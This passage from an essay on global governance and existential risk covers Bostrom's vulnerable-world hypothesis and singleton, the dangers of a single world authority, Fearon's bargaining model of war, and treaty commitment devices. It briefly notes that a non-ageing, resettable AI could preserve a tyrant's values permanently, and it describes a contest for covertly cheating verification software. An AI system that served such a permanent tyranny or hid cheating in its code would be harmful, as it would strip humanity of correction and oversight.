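The same paper predicts growing freedom and diversity. Heylighen sensibly reconciles these two seemingly contradictory predictions by pointing to the traffic code. Which side of the road people drive on is arbitrary, but once everyone accepts the same side, they can go more or less wherever they like. People could similarly agree on a few rules and still lead very different lives.

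Heylighen expects people to reach agreement by adopting whatever they meet most often, but they may then converge on much more than the rules of the road. They could also end up with fewer languages, fewer schools of medicine and fewer ideas about how to live. He wants a variety of strategies because it helps a society cope with surprises, but nothing in this process protects that variety. So far, though, the problem may be too little convergence. Ronfeldt, writing in 2025, says it is abundantly clear that global communication has not made people's values more alike.

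Agreement on values wouldn't remove the conflict. Two patients who agree about the importance of health can still both want the last ventilator. In 2021 governments competed for vaccines because they all valued their citizens' health. The traffic code is a misleadingly easy case because no driver gains by being the only one on the wrong side of the road.

Assadi writes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that a group has no free-rider problem, strictly speaking, if whatever benefits each member also benefits the group. For the conflict to disappear, people would have to care about strangers as much as about themselves, or at least care mostly about the same outcomes. Assadi considers several reasons preferences might move in that direction. Some political disagreements are really about facts, such as whether a policy reduces poverty, and better research might settle them. If there are moral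 truths, people might gradually discover them.

Assadi also discusses how growing wealth affects conflict. Wealth gives people more to steal from each other, but it also makes them want each extra dollar less. He cites an argument by Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, that the second effect is stronger, so prosperity makes conflict less attractive. That may well be true of fights over land or money, but it is less true of fights over a scarce vaccine, since rich people want to survive at least as much as poor people do. Assadi also warns that the argument depends on current human psychology, which may change.

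### Bostrom's case for stronger global governance

Even if people's interests do not merge, a single authority at the top could settle their disputes. Bostrom calls this a singleton, an authority that nobody below it can overrule or break away from. It could be an elected world government, a dictator, an AI system, or a mature global brain if it acted as a single agent.

A singleton doesn't have to abolish countries, and it may be hard to say exactly when a singleton exists. Assadi, for example, isn't sure whether the United States was one state or several between 1781 and 1789, when the Articles of Confederation left most power with the individual states.

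Bostrom's vulnerable-world hypothesis is an argument for moving some way towards such an authority. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they first change how they govern themselves (quoted at length in Nielsen, 2023, *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*). Bostrom says that states cannot now reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, that the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

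He asks readers to imagine that physicists in the 1930s had found an easy way to make nuclear weapons. Developing the real ones cost over $20 billion in today's money, but nobody knew beforehand that it would be so difficult. Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion costs only about $50,000 as electricity, so the price of energy does not keep such weapons out of most people's hands.

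Ordinary policing would not be enough if nuclear weapons were easy to make. Suppose one person in a million would use one, which is about 8,000 people worldwide. If the police independently stop each of them 99.9% of the time, the chance of stopping them all is 0.999⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.03%. With a 99.99% success rate, the chance rises to 45%, and even with 99.9999% there is nearly a 1% chance that somebody succeeds. Every country's safety would depend on the country with the worst police.

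Bostrom concludes that stabilising such a world would take extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. In his most extreme illustration, everybody wears a "freedom tag" that lets officers monitor what they do. Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but is very reluctant to accept this remedy. He asks whether people could design surveillance that both stops catastrophes and protects liberty, though he doesn't have a design yet. Bostrom also recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks. This would be worth doing even if the hypothesis were false. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

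The argument supports global authority over dangers that a few people anywhere could unleash, but it is a much weaker case for global control of everything else. Deflecting an asteroid, for example, does not require monitoring everyone on Earth.

### What could go wrong with only one

Whether a single decision-maker is safer depends on how far the effects of a mistake spread. Suppose ten countries face the same decision, and each has an independent 10% chance of getting it disastrously wrong. Suppose also that a world authority would have only a 5% chance, because it could consult the best experts from all ten.

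| | Ten separate countries | One world authority |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone suffers, if a mistake harms only those under the government that made it | 1 in 10 billion | 5% |
| Everyone suffers, if any one government's mistake harms the whole world | 65% | 5% |

A disastrous farming policy belongs in the first row, and careless rules for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses belong in the second. The figure of 1 in 10 billion is far too low for real countries, because they copy each other and can make the same errors. But the comparison suggests giving a world authority control over the second kind of decision and not the first.

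Separate countries also make mistakes easier to notice. In 1948 the Soviet government suppressed genetics in favour of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whom Stalin supported. Soviet biologists who objected lost their jobs, and some had already died in prison. Geneticists in other countries carried on, so when Lysenko lost power in the 1960s, his country had a working science to return to. A world government with the same policy might have left nobody to show that he was wrong.

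Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that the rulers of a worldwide dictatorship would have no outside world from which to learn that a better way of life was possible. They could also let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Robin Hanson, another economist, expects even a well-meaning world government to decay gradually, because it would have no competitors to keep it efficient.

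Dictatorships have usually changed when the dictator died and his successors disagreed about what to do next. Advanced AI might remove this limit. Assadi points out that AI systems need not age, and that someone could reset them to an earlier state if their goals began to drift. He describes this as a way for humanity to keep the values it has chosen, but the same method would preserve a tyrant's values equally well. A permanent tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe because it would destroy humanity's long-term potential.

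A single planetary decision-maker would not necessarily remove the conflict. Regions, parties and ministries would compete for control of it, and that control would be worth more than control of any government today. A single authority also does not always act on its own decisions. The United States federal government, for example, missed its deadline for finding dangerous asteroids.

### Two countries that know everything and still fight

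Assadi also asks whether independent actors could cooperate well enough to do without a world government. He worries about what he calls an evolutionary future, one that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen. His example is early farmers, who were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers but won the fights over land because there were more of them.

He names three things that might prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination between independent actors, or defences so good that people can ignore their competitors. If you give the first a 30% chance, and each of the others a 30% chance if the ones before it fail, the chance of getting none is 0.7³, or about 34%. The third option is not much help against most shared dangers, such as a pandemic, so without a world government, protection from them depends on coordination.

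Some failures to coordinate come from bad judgement, and better advice might prevent them. Assadi suggests that Germany, Russia and Austria might have avoided the First World War if their leaders had understood how long and destructive it would be. But he draws on the political scientist James Fearon to explain why perfectly rational parties can fail too.

One reason is private information. Two countries that agree on who would probably win a war can divide the disputed land accordingly and avoid fighting. But they may disagree if each knows things about its own forces that the other does not. Sharing this information could be dangerous. For example, the United States might struggle to prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without revealing something that would help an enemy prevent the retaliation.

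A global brain ought to be good at this kind of problem, but the other reason would remain even if everyone knew everything. Assadi illustrates the problem with a country that has a 60% chance of winning a war and would become stronger if it received 60% of the disputed resources.

Suppose Northland and Southland both claim a territory worth 100. A war would cost each of them 10, and the winner would take everything. Both know that Northland would win 60% of the time, so they expect the following from a war:

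- Northland: 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50
- Southland: 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30

If they divide the territory 60–40 instead, each is better off by 10. But any share large enough to satisfy Northland includes the hills above Southland's capital, and an army on those hills would win 80% of the time. Once it holds them, Northland can threaten a second war, from which the two would expect:

- Northland: 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70
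- Southland: 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10

In a later bargain, Northland can demand 90 percent of the territory, and Southland will do no better by fighting then. Northland will insist on at least 70 percent, which leaves Southland between 10 and 30 percent. Southland can get 30 percent by fighting today, so it fights. This calculation ignores anything Southland might earn from its share in the meantime.

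Northland is willing to promise never to ask for more than 60, because peace on those terms is worth more to it than war. Southland knows that the promise is sincere, but also that Northland will later have a reason to break it. They therefore go to war, and together expect to end up with 80 instead of 100. Both sides already understand the situation correctly, so a more intelligent network would only help them see sooner that the promise could not be relied on.

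Protection against catastrophes involves many promises like this. A government with vaccine factories can sincerely agree to share its doses when there is no pandemic, and then face voters who want to keep them all when one comes. In the laboratory games on public goods, players who did not know the target pledged generously and then paid much less than they had promised.

### Whether technology could make promises binding

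Assadi discusses several ways for countries to bind themselves. One, proposed by Jon Hovi and his colleagues, is for members of environmental treaties to hand over a large deposit in advance and lose it if they break the rules. In the example, breaking the agreement would gain Northland at most 90 − 60 = 30. A deposit of more than 30 would therefore make its promise believable, as long as someone could hold the money safely and would refuse to return it if Northland broke the agreement. Countries might not trust a bank in a rival's capital to do that. Cryptographic escrow services, which release money according to a program, may eventually help, but Assadi says their typical users are currently criminals.

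Rival countries might also jointly build machines that enforce a treaty automatically. Each would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the design, and a 2015 programming contest showed how hard that could be. Entrants had to write software for checking nuclear warheads before a country dismantled them, which would look honest to expert judges but secretly help one side cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

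To deal with private information, Assadi suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing anything else. A reliable lie detector would let leaders show how determined they were. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to cooperate almost perfectly by showing each other their code, but Assadi is doubtful because, if those systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be nearly as hard to interpret as a human brain. Better technology could also make deception easier, and he thinks it is too early to be confident about whether it will help honesty or deception more.

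He suggests that improving coordination between countries may be more promising than working towards a world government, and some forms of coordination need very little technology. In the 1970s, the licensed fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots and assigned them by lot. Each day, every boat moved to the next spot, so everybody had a turn at the best ones. The fishers could enforce the system themselves, because anyone who took another fisher's spot would find its rightful user there, with good reason to object.
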